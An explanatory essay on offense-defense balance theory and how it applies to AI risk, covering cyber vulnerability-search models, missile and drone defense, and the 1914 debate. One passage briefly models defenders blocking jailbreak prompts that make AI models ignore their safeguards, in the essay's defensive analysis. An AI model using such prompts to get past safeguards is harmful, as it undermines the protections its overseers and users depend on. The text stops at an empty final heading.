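# How assumptions about offense and defense shape arguments about AI risk

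## What it means for offense or defense to have the advantage

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it. The idea comes from the study of war between states. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) recounts how diplomats at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried and failed to restrict "offensive" weapons. From the late 1970s, political scientists developed theories about when conquest is easy and what happens when it is. Writers on cybersecurity later borrowed the idea. It now recurs in arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will do more for people who want to start a pandemic than for people who want to stop one, whether a single AI system could overpower everyone else, and whether several AI powers could hold one another in check.

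People often argue about AI risk without mentioning the balance between offense and defense. Someone says that AI will soon let anyone make a bioweapon, and someone else replies that AI will also make the vaccine. Both statements could be true, so they don't settle which side has the advantage. Without giving a reason, the first person assumes that an attacker with AI can do harm faster or more cheaply than a society with AI can prevent it, and the second assumes the opposite.

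### The security dilemma

Much of the theory starts from Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which asked why states that are content with what they have still arm against each other and sometimes fight. Part of the answer is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but Britain before the First World War could not protect itself so harmlessly. It needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a threat. Jervis thinks the British were partly right but overlooked how their own fleet threatened German trade and colonies.

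Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is the balance between offense and defense. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance also affects whether an arms race ends. Suppose defense has the advantage, and 50 cents of new forces offsets each dollar the other side adds. If one state spends an extra $100 million, its neighbor can restore its own safety with $50 million, the first state then responds with $25 million, and the increases die out at about $200 million in total. If offense has the advantage and it takes $1.50 to offset each dollar, the same initial increase leads to responses of $150 million and then $225 million, and the two sides never reach a point where both can stop.

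The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought they could not, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Jervis concedes that there is no clean line but argues that some cases are clear. Fortifications are defensive because they cannot advance, and heavy mobile artillery is most useful for attacking them. For other weapons, the answer depends on the setting. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they covered the advancing troops. When the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognize each other, other states can spot an aggressor early by what it buys, and a treaty banning offensive weapons becomes possible.

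Crossing the two variables gives Jervis four situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The security dilemma remains, but states can often find policies that leave all of them safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can pay; preparations for it give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces |

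Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right. Fortified positions are usually hard to attack, but the armies behind them can also march out. Nuclear forces can fall into any of the four categories. The worst case is two states with vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles, and the best is two states that keep their missiles on submarines, so long as neither can hunt submarines well. A submarine's missiles can destroy a city in retaliation but are little use for finding another submarine, so each side can build as many missiles as it likes without endangering the other's.

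AI seems to belong mostly in the top row, where offensive and defensive capabilities are hard to tell apart. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) describes advanced AI systems as dual-use, with some exceptions. For example, the pattern recognition that detects a network intrusion can also help someone design one that escapes detection. If AI is mostly dual-use, a rival's investment in it reveals little about the rival's plans, and it matters a great deal whether offense or defense has the advantage.

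### Three definitions

Researchers have several ways to measure whether attacking or defending is easier. Lynn-Jones, an editor of the journal *International Security*, proposed a ratio of investments. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example from his earlier work: if a state must spend $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. A higher ratio means a stronger defense.

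Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, also use a ratio: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the small difference from Lynn-Jones's version matters. A fixed 3:1 ratio implies that an attacker needs exactly $6 million to overcome $2 million of defenses. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio can vary with how much the defender has deployed. An attacker might need $3 million against $1 million of defenses but $8 million against $2 million, so the balance would move from 3:1 to 4:1 with no new invention on either side. Garfinkel and Dafoe also allow for partial or uncertain success by using contest success functions, formulas that give the attacker's expected success from what each side has invested.

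The offense-defense balance can also be expressed as a probability. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, suggests asking how likely a determined aggressor is to conquer and subjugate a state with comparable resources. If new weapons raise that chance from one in ten to three in ten, the balance has shifted toward offense, although the defender still wins most of the time.

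"Offense-dominant" can mean two things. Van Evera holds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses the term for times when conquest is merely easier than usual. In the stricter sense, a kind of conflict is offense-dominant only if a given effort achieves more in attack than in defense. Someone who says that AI will make cyberattack offense-dominant may mean either. The looser claim is easier to support, but it implies less. If the budget an attacker needs falls from 3:1 to 2:1 relative to the defender's, defenders are worse off, but a defender who can match the attacker's budget still holds.

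The definitions also differ in what they count. Van Evera includes military doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances along with technology. Lynn-Jones reports that critics think a balance that includes everything that makes conquest easy is impossible to measure. They also argue that such a broad definition makes the theory's main prediction, that there is more war when conquest is easy, true by definition. The narrower, technological definition seems more useful for arguments about AI, since they are usually about what a new technology changes while everything else stays the same.

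Even the narrow version of the offense-defense balance has no agreed measurement. Lynn-Jones imagines how the US Army might measure it each year at its training center at Fort Irwin in California. A defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on any existing conventional weapons and must hold a position. An attacking commander gets more and more money until the attack succeeds, say, 70 or 90 percent of the time, and the sum required is that year's figure. He compares it to a consumer price index, which is arbitrary in its details but good for showing a trend. Most claims about AI and the balance have no comparable measurement behind them, and a skeptic could fairly ask what the equivalent exercise would be.

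### Striking first

Jervis's concept of the offense-defense balance combined two questions. One was how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar spent on attack. The other was whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to attack or to wait. Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating the gain from moving first as a separate concept, first-strike advantage, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them.

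Whether offense costs less than defense is a separate question from whether striking first brings an advantage. If two states keep their missiles on open launch pads, whichever fires first may destroy the other's on the ground, whatever the missiles cost. If the missiles are instead on submarines that no one can find, cities are just as easy to destroy, but firing first gains nothing because the victim's submarines can still retaliate. According to Jervis, the relative cost of offense and defense matters most for arms races, which take years, while an advantage in striking first can turn a crisis into a war.

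The ease of attack still affects how much a state gains by moving first. Van Evera gives the example of a surprise attack that turns a state's 1:2 inferiority in forces into a 2:1 superiority. If conquest takes a 3:1 advantage, the attacker has gained little. If it takes only 1.5:1, the surprise attack has decided the war. Easier offense therefore makes moving first more tempting, but it does not by itself create the opportunity to do so. Evidence about the relative ease of attack and defense is only part of the case that a state must act before its rival builds a powerful AI.

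### Destroying, seizing and holding

Garfinkel and Dafoe write of "an" offense-defense balance because any such balance is relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Lynn-Jones, writing in the older debate, had similarly concluded that scholars should stop looking for "the" balance.

The actors matter because the same weapons can leave two states in different positions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was surrounded by sea and could wait to see what an ambitious power on the Continent would do, but Austria had strong neighbors on its borders and would be in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear. Infrastructure can matter as much as weapons. The British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan's shortage of roads and railways because it prevented Russia from using its larger army against India.

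The attacker's aim matters even more. Destroying a city requires only a way to reach it with enough force. Seizing it requires defeating the defenders and getting troops inside, and holding it requires garrisons, supplies and some compliance from the residents. Jervis notes that conquest usually gets harder the deeper the attacker pushes, as supply lines lengthen and the defenders fight for their own country. But once an attacker has taken ground, holding it is a defensive task, so a technology that favors defense can protect a conqueror's early gains. In the First World War, for example, the strength of the defense made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out of France.

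The difference between destroying a target and conquering territory is sharpest with nuclear weapons. No one has a reliable defense of cities against a large nuclear attack, so destroying them is easy, but warheads cannot occupy territory. Jervis called the result "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence" because attacking makes no sense when the attacker will be destroyed in turn. He argued that the effect resembles an advantage for the defense. At the time, the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and both superpowers could be secure at once. The threat of retaliation is also much less effective at forcing a rival out of a position it already holds than at deterring an attack. Nuclear weapons therefore favor offense when the aim is to destroy a city, but this is little evidence that they favor it when the aim is conquest.

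Evidence that AI makes it easier to kill large numbers of people does not show that AI makes it easier to rule them. But the reassurance Jervis finds in deterrence depends on the attacker having something to lose and the victim being able to identify the attacker.

### Four quantities that arguments about AI run together

Even with the aim and the actors fixed, "attack is easier" can refer to several different things.

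An advantage may mean a difference in relative cost, which most of the definitions above try to capture. Money is the obvious measure, but Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the well-being each side gives up is often more relevant to strategy, though harder to measure.

An offensive advantage may mean that the defender has too little time to respond. Even a cheap defense can arrive too late. Jervis observes that a state can wait and see before reacting if a surprise attack cannot destroy it, while other states have to act at the first ambiguous sign. The important factor here is often the deployment lag, the time between a defense becoming available and its being in use where people need it. For example, a vaccine protects nobody until it has been manufactured, shipped and administered, and a software patch does not protect a machine until the owner installs it.

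Having more possible attackers can raise the chance that an attack succeeds, even if the cost of each attempt and the quality of the defense stay the same. Suppose an attack fails 99 times in 100. One group that tries it once has a 1 percent chance of success, but if a hundred groups each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. Traditional theorists had little reason to dwell on this because they dealt with a modest number of states.

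The advantage also depends on how much one success achieves. Jervis writes that people are easy to kill but states are not, and he quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." Van Evera adds that when conquest is easy, a small victory can supply the means for a larger one. A contagious disease spreads beyond its first victim, while the theft of one company's records leaves other companies mostly unaffected.

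Corsi and colleagues list six factors that help show where AI might affect these quantities: a system's raw capability; who can access and control it; how easily users can adapt it; how it spreads and how its developers release it; what safeguards surround it; and the social and technical setting. They treat society as a whole as the defender. Access and release mainly affect the number of attackers, although tight restrictions can also keep a useful system from defenders. Adaptability affects response time, since it lets both sides repurpose a system quickly. Capability affects cost and what one success can do. Their example of a narrow but deep capability is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. It can aid both the search for new treatments and the design of harmful biological agents.

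Corsi and colleagues suspect that offense often has a built-in edge, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. This argument about effort is plausible, and they illustrate it with deepfakes, but they don't quantify the edge or weight the factors they list. They also hold that one AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another, so there may be no single answer to whether AI favors the attacker, even for that system.

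On this view, the two people arguing about the bioweapon and the vaccine hardly contradict each other. "Anyone can make a bioweapon" is mostly a claim about the number of attackers. "AI will make the vaccine" is a claim about what defenders will be able to design, not about how long the vaccine takes to reach people or how much harm the disease does first. To get further, each would have to ask what the other's argument concludes, which balance it assumes (for what aim and between which actors), how good the evidence for that balance is, and what follows if the assumption is wrong.

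## How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that AI will often shift the offense-defense balance even if it strengthens attackers and defenders equally, because the balance can depend on how much both sides invest, even when the ratio between their investments stays the same.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall. An attacker can walk through any gap, so a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

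### Two ways to measure the effect

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a general contest success function:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S is a measure of how well the attack goes, such as the area of land captured. E[S] is the expected value of S. Investments can be measured in dollars or in capabilities, such as numbers of missiles. The choice of unit matters for AI because a tool that finds twice as many software flaws per dollar doubles a side's investment in capability while its budget stays the same.

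They derive two measures from this function. Ratio-for-success sets a target for the attacker and compares D with the smallest A that reaches it:

ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) equals the target)

A higher number means an easier attack, the opposite of Lynn-Jones's ratio. Success-from-a-ratio instead holds the ratio of the two sides' investments constant. If the defender always invests r times as much as the attacker, the measure is F(D/r, D), the attacker's expected success at each level of the defender's investment, D.

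Garfinkel and Dafoe then ask how these measures change as D grows. In what they call "offensive-then-defensive" scaling (OD-scaling), growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

### Searching for software flaws

Their cyberattack model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. The "defender" here is everyone with an interest in fixing the software. Suppose a program contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random until none are left. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. The defender misses a share of them equal to (N − min(N, D)) / N. Multiplying the two gives the number of zero days the attacker can expect:

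E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When each side invests one unit of effort, the attacker finds a single flaw, which the defender has probably missed. When each invests nine, both find nearly everything. The attacker does best in between. The ratio of attacker to defender effort needed to expect one zero day follows the same pattern: the attacker needs about 1.1 units against the defender's 1, only 2 against 5, and 10 against 9. If the defender invests more than 9, no amount of attacker effort is enough.

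If a new AI tool doubles the number of flaws each side can find, the effect depends on how many each side found before. If each found one, the attacker's expected zero days rise from 0.9 to 1.6. If each found five, they fall from 2.5 to zero. Doubling helps the attacker only when each side previously found less than a third of the flaws, and it hurts the attacker above that point. Even an attacker with twice the defender's effort, who expects five zero days when the defender invests 5 units, expects none when the defender invests 10.

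The security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that defenders' searches do little to reduce the supply of zero days, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws. In the model, this is true at low levels of effort, when both sides find few of the flaws, and false when they find most of them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecasts a similar course for AI, with a rough transition followed by an advantage for defense.

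Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a technology can affect the balance by raising A and D without changing the function F, though people who ask about its effect usually look for a new kind of conflict or a change in F. They expect such increases to matter more with AI, since running another copy of a program often costs very little.

### Breaking through a front line

Their model of a ground invasion has the same pattern. The attacker chooses where to strike, and the defender, who doesn't know where that will be, spreads its forces evenly over N points. At each point, the attacker needs B times the defender's force to break through. Force beyond a limit, M, isn't useful at any one point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make a better target for artillery. The attacker does best by filling as many points as it can up to that limit. The force that gets through at each point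 is the attacker's force there minus B times the defender's, or nothing if the defender holds.

Suppose there are ten points, breaking through requires a 2:1 ratio, and forces are measured in units of M. If each side has 2 units, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total. If each side has 4 units, the attacker can strike at four points, but the defender now has 0.4 at each, so only 0.2 gets through at each point, or 0.8 in total. If each side has 5 units, the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is just enough to stop one unit. Even an attacker with 10 units would fail against this defense, because it could strike at more points but still with only one unit at each.

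The idea that defenders need a certain number of troops per mile of front goes back to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart. Garfinkel and Dafoe also cite a 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, which has several dozen parameters and yields the same prediction. The agreement between the models suggests that the pattern does not depend on the simplicity of Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model, but it does not test the prediction against many real wars.

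They illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, which forced the German army to spread out over many plausible sites. At the beaches they chose, the Allies had far more troops than the defenders. They still struggled, and suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders, because landing from the sea is so hard. Allied troops also seem to have been close to the maximum useful density, and Sword Beach in particular was congested. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible site more comfortably. With much smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything on the mainland.

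### Why missiles and drones may differ

To see where else OD-scaling might occur, Garfinkel and Dafoe divide any attack into "attack vectors," such as points on a front or flaws in a program. Four conditions are together sufficient for OD-scaling, though not necessary:

- Local defense superiority: a defender who covers a vector as fully as possible stops almost everything there.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every vector that fully.
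- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to get well ahead of the defender on at least one vector and achieve something there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds on any vector, and almost nothing if it fails on all of them.

Missile defense probably doesn't allow saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that defends itself by firing missiles at incoming missiles. If the defender spreads D interceptors evenly over A incoming missiles, the expected number of hits on the ship is:

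E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose an interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and a missile that gets past the interceptors has a 50 percent chance of hitting the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one expected hit, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. The attacker keeps gaining as both sides add more. This would stop only if the ship could launch enough interceptors to form a virtual wall, but that many interceptors would interfere with one another and might hit friendly forces. A single ship also has limited room to store and launch them.

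Defense against drone swarms looks similar, since defensive drones try to destroy attacking drones before they get within range. But drones can coordinate closely, hover in one place and take on several attackers in turn, so filling the air around a target with them is more feasible. Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling plausible but far from certain here. Growing swarms would probably help attackers at first, and might later help defenders. If guns turn out to be the main defense against swarms, the relative number of drones on each side matters less.

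Local defense superiority can also fail. A defender that covers every threat may still be unable to stop one it knows about. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites the missile case in arguing that some AI capabilities may favor offense. In its example, a very capable protein-prediction system may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker system.

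### If the flaws never run out

The software model assumes a fixed number of flaws. If the program in the example had 12 flaws instead of 10, ten units of effort on each side would leave the attacker with about 1.7 zero days instead of none. Real software keeps changing, and Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that even a fix can introduce a new flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run prediction that automated search will decisively favor defense therefore depends on defenders being able to find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

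The model also assumes that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns do not change the basic mechanism, but the rate at which returns diminish determines how much effort it takes to reach saturation. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the rate of discovery as C × t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching, C is roughly the initial rate, and α measures how quickly new flaws get harder to find. The total number of flaws found levels off if α is greater than 1, but keeps growing without limit, at a slowing rate, if α is less than 1. For a simple automated technique that feeds a program randomly altered inputs, α was between 2 and 4. For participants in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws, it was about 0.4, which means that doubling the search time yields about 1.5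 times as many flaws.

Lohn and Jackson therefore warn that more creative search tools could keep finding large numbers of new flaws. They concede that the number of flaws is finite, but in 2022 they saw no sign that human searchers were close to finding them all. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla is more optimistic about its Firefox browser and expects defenders to be able to find all the flaws. It says that AI has found no flaw there that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and that the browser's modular design limits its complexity. If Mozilla is right, finding every flaw is a realistic goal for some well-maintained programs, but we could not assume the same of less carefully maintained software.

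In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) compare finite and growing sets of attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, over many rounds. They assume that the defender has at least some minimum chance, ε, of discovering each unblocked attack in each round, and that repairs work and last. If the number of possible attacks, N, is finite, the defender will eventually block them all. The chance that any remain unblocked after t rounds is at most N × (1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 possible attacks and an ε of 1 percent, about 990 rounds are enough for 95 percent confidence that all are blocked.

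If the set of attacks grows forever, some attack may always be open, even though the defender can eventually block any particular one. For example, a defender who blocks one attack each day from an endless list will eventually reach every attack on it but will never finish the list. An attacker who keeps looking needs to find only one of the attacks that remain.

### If both sides find the same flaws

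Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the attacker finds flaws independently of the defender. If the two tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. In the extreme case, where equal effort leads both sides to identical flaws, the attacker gets no zero days at any level of investment. AI could increase this overlap, because many people on both sides would use the same few tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effect could even offset the attacker's initial gains from better search.

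Some evidence suggests that this is happening. The Linux kernel's guide to reporting *Security bugs* tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because several researchers often report the same one on the same day. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) quotes a member of Red Hat's cryptography team who has seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw while the first report was still confidential.

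But even the same tool doesn't always find the same flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two runs of each of several models. Depending on the model, 35 to 83 percent of the flaws confirmed in either run were confirmed in both. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same code five times. Of the flaws they found that were on the benchmark's reference list, 85 percent appeared in all five runs. Of their other findings, some of which may be false alarms, 14 percent appeared in all five runs and about half in only one. Overlap may therefore be high for the more obvious flaws and much lower for the rest, which would leave some for attackers to find.

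Finding the same flaws as the attacker also helps the defender only if repair is quick. In the model, a flaw that both sides find stops being a zero day and drops out of the attacker's total. In practice, an attacker who finds it on the same day as the defender can use it until the fix is in place. For this reason, Bachmeyer argues that maintainers should stop keeping AI-discovered flaws confidential if secrecy slows the repair. If defenders can only watch weaknesses and not fix them, finding more may not help at all, because defenders have to spread their attention over a longer list while the attacker picks one.

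### If the contest continues

The general model has only one round, in which both sides commit everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. Later models suggest that the effect of adding rounds depends on what the attacker can learn and how the defenses fit together.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers defenses in layers, where an attacker has to get past all of them. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and there are N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is:

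L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If a defense has ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance that any of five attempts gets through is about 0.1 percent. Each extra layer lets the defender withstand about 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk, so 17 more layers would offset a millionfold increase in attacks. Scaling up therefore favors the defender here as long as the number of layers keeps growing, even slowly, unlike in the wall example, where an attacker needed only one gap to get in.

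This result requires the layers to fail independently and the attacker to learn nothing from failure. If attackers can defeat any layer on the second try and it stays broken, they need only 2n attempts to get through n layers. The defender then has to detect them before they get through. In Lohn's example, there are 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected. This keeps the chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through below 5 percent. Lohn also notes that people may find it hard to work behind so many defenses.

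Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, is less encouraging. Bono's attackers direct their investment at whatever defenses they face, so that if a defender gets good at detection, they invest in evasion. The probability of a breach is:

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

Here a is the attacker's investment in AI, d is the defender's, and q₀ is the probability of a breach before either invests. As a grows, the potency of attacks, h(a), rises and the effectiveness of each unit of defense, δ(a), falls. The parameter s scales the value of the defender's investment.

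With this formula, the order of OD-scaling can reverse, so that defenders gain at first and lose later. For example, let q₀ be 50 percent, h(a) be the square root of 1 + a, and δ(a) be 2/(1 + a). The breach probability is 50 percent when neither side invests, and about 41, 44, 52 and 63 percent when each side invests 1, 3, 8 and 24 units. Defenders lose later because the attacker's investment reduces the value of each new unit of defense. Bono lets each side choose its own investment, so the two need not grow equally. The formula has no saturation point, so no finite investment by the defender brings the risk to zero.

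Bono also finds that when defenders can't use what they learn from one target to protect others, a defender with more and more systems to protect can end up with almost no effective defense on each. With full sharing of these lessons, the number of systems no longer affects the relative effectiveness of attack and defense. Bono expects defenders to share too little, since the benefits go largely to others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also models an arms race over time, and finds that an initial advantage for offense in causing systemic damage compounds as capabilities accumulate.

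### If defenders don't invest

OD-scaling describes what happens when both sides invest more. If instead the defender in the software example keeps investing 1 unit while the attacker's investment grows from 1 unit to 10, the expected number of zero days rises from 0.9 to 9 and never falls.

Murphy and Stone argue that many companies are in roughly this position. These "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In a UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Weak security may have been a reasonable gamble while skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so attackers can go after companies that were not worth the trouble before. Murphy and Stone expect many of these companies to spend more on defense only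 after suffering substantial damage.

Even when AI strengthens both attackers and defenders, one side may gain more. If a browser's developers already find most of its flaws, better search tools for everyone could help them fix most of the flaws attackers can still use. But the same tools mainly increase the number of people who can break into a company that doesn't install the fixes. The effect in a particular conflict depends on how much of the attack surface the defender already covers, how fast that surface is growing, and whether the defender will keep up.

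## War in Europe: 1914 and the record since 1400

Europe's wars supply most of the historical evidence about the offense-defense balance, and the First World War inspired much of the theory. Germany began its main advance on France, through Belgium, on August 5, 1914, and France attacked into Alsace-Lorraine two days later. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe attribute both attacks to a shared belief that offense had the advantage, which led each side to prefer attacking to waiting.

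Both were wrong. German troops drove the French back almost immediately at Mulhouse. The Germans nearly reached Paris, lost the First Battle of the Marne, and dug in along the river Aisne. The front then stayed fairly static for most of the war. At the Second Battle of Champagne in 1915, the French had three times as many men and guns as the Germans at the point of attack but still could not break through.

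According to Van Evera, fast-firing rifles and machine guns, barbed wire, and trenches gave the defender a large advantage wherever the attack came. He adds that railroads let the defender bring up reinforcements faster than the attacker, who could not use the same lines because retreating troops tore up the track and countries used different gauges.

### The "cult of the offensive"

According to Van Evera, Europe's armies had convinced themselves of the opposite view. From about 1890 they adopted increasingly offensive plans and persuaded politicians and the public that the next war would be short. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army because "the affair will already have been settled" by the time the reservists arrived.

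Van Evera thinks this belief, though mistaken, was a prime cause of the war. A state that expects conquest to be easy, rightly or wrongly, has more to fear from falling behind and more to gain by fighting before it does. In his account, Germany and Austria provoked the crisis of July 1914 partly because an arms race on land was about to leave them more vulnerable. Russia and France mobilized early for fear of being caught unprepared. Britain and France did little to restrain Russia because they felt its defeat would put them in too much danger. Germany gave little weight to British intervention because it expected to overrun France before British help could matter. Governments also kept their plans secret, which led to blunders once the crisis began.

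Other scholars reject this story. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues from newly available evidence that German leaders went to war to dominate the Continent, not out of fear that their enemies would move first, and that they knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. The historian Stephen Schuker, in *World World I Anniversary* (2014), also denies that the world stumbled into the war. Jack Snyder, whose book on the offensive doctrines of 1914 had helped establish the older view, replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

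If Lieber is right, the trenches still show that defense was strong, but 1914 is no longer a good example of a mistaken belief about the balance causing a war. That would hurt the theory more than losing one case normally would because, as Lieber points out, scholars largely derived the theory from 1914 and then tested it on the same case.

Whatever Germany's leaders thought in 1914, planners have tended to overrate offense. Bressler and colleagues list six invasions whose planners expected a quick victory and got years of attrition: Japan's of Korea in 1592, Austria-Hungary's of Serbia in 1914, Japan's of China in 1937, Germany's of the Soviet Union in 1941, North Korea's of South Korea in 1950, and Iraq's of Iran in 1980. Leaders have also made the opposite mistake. In the late 1930s, Van Evera writes, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underrated what German tanks could do. This made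 them less likely to panic and strike first, but also less willing to join forces against Hitler, because German expansion frightened them less than it should have.

### Is war more likely when conquest is easy?

Beyond the case of 1914, Van Evera claims that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders think it is. Easy conquest tempts aggressors. It also pushes peaceful states to expand, because their existing borders no longer protect them, and to resist a neighbor's small gains more fiercely. Agreements become harder to reach because cheating brings greater gains.

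He tested the claim on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. For Europe, he rated each period by whether military and diplomatic conditions favored aggressors or defenders, and compared the ratings with the amount of war among the great powers. Diplomatic conditions favor defenders when, for example, the victim can rely on a strong neutral country for help.

| Period | Military conditions favored | Military and diplomatic conditions together favored | Leaders thought that together they favored | War among great powers |
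|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
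| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

War has been more common when leaders believed that offense had the advantage. It has also been more common when offense actually had the advantage, but that link is somewhat weaker, and 1890–1918 is the big exception to it. In China, mass infantry and better siege engines made conquest easier from about 550 BCE. Wars became more violent, and China went from some two hundred states in the eighth century BCE to one by the late third.

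Van Evera's ratings for Europe are his own "author's estimates," and he made them knowing which periods had been peaceful, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. He admits that the data are sketchy but thinks they would have to be very different to change the result. With only eight periods, though, changing two or three ratings would matter a lot.

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objects to counting diplomacy in the balance at all. He was responding to an earlier version of the test, and he says nearly all of its explanatory power came from whether Britain and Bismarck were acting to restrain aggressors. He considers this close to the circularity that other critics see in broad definitions of the balance. The published table has the same problem for 1856–71, when military conditions favored neither side and British isolation tipped the rating toward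 aggressors. British isolation may well explain Bismarck's wars, but we learn little from it about what a new weapon does.

Even the purely military ratings are open to dispute. Van Evera holds that defense recovered after 1815 because Europe's restored monarchies gave up the mass armies Napoleon had used. Fearon replies that the monarchies still knew how to raise such armies. He argues that if every state keeps a small army but any state could build a huge one, the first to do so has a very large offensive advantage.

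A weapon's effect depends on how armies use it. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* that the same technological change can have opposite effects depending on how forces are employed. According to a review of *Military Power* (2005), his theory gives doctrine at least as large a role in victory as numbers or technology. In 1940, for example, the difference that mattered was how each side used its tanks. Germany concentrated nearly all its armor in ten fast divisions, while France spread more of its tanks among the infantry.

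Fearon would say that Germany's success in 1940 reflects a shift in power toward Germany and not a shift toward offense. To judge how tanks affect the offense-defense balance, we would have to look at what happens when both sides use them well. By the 1970s and 1980s both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had large tank forces, and the conventional view was that defense had the advantage on the front between them. It is easy to confuse the two kinds of shift in arguments about AI, because one side's head start with a new technology can make attack look easy in general when it is easy only for that side and only while its lead lasts.

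### Why easier offense might prevent wars

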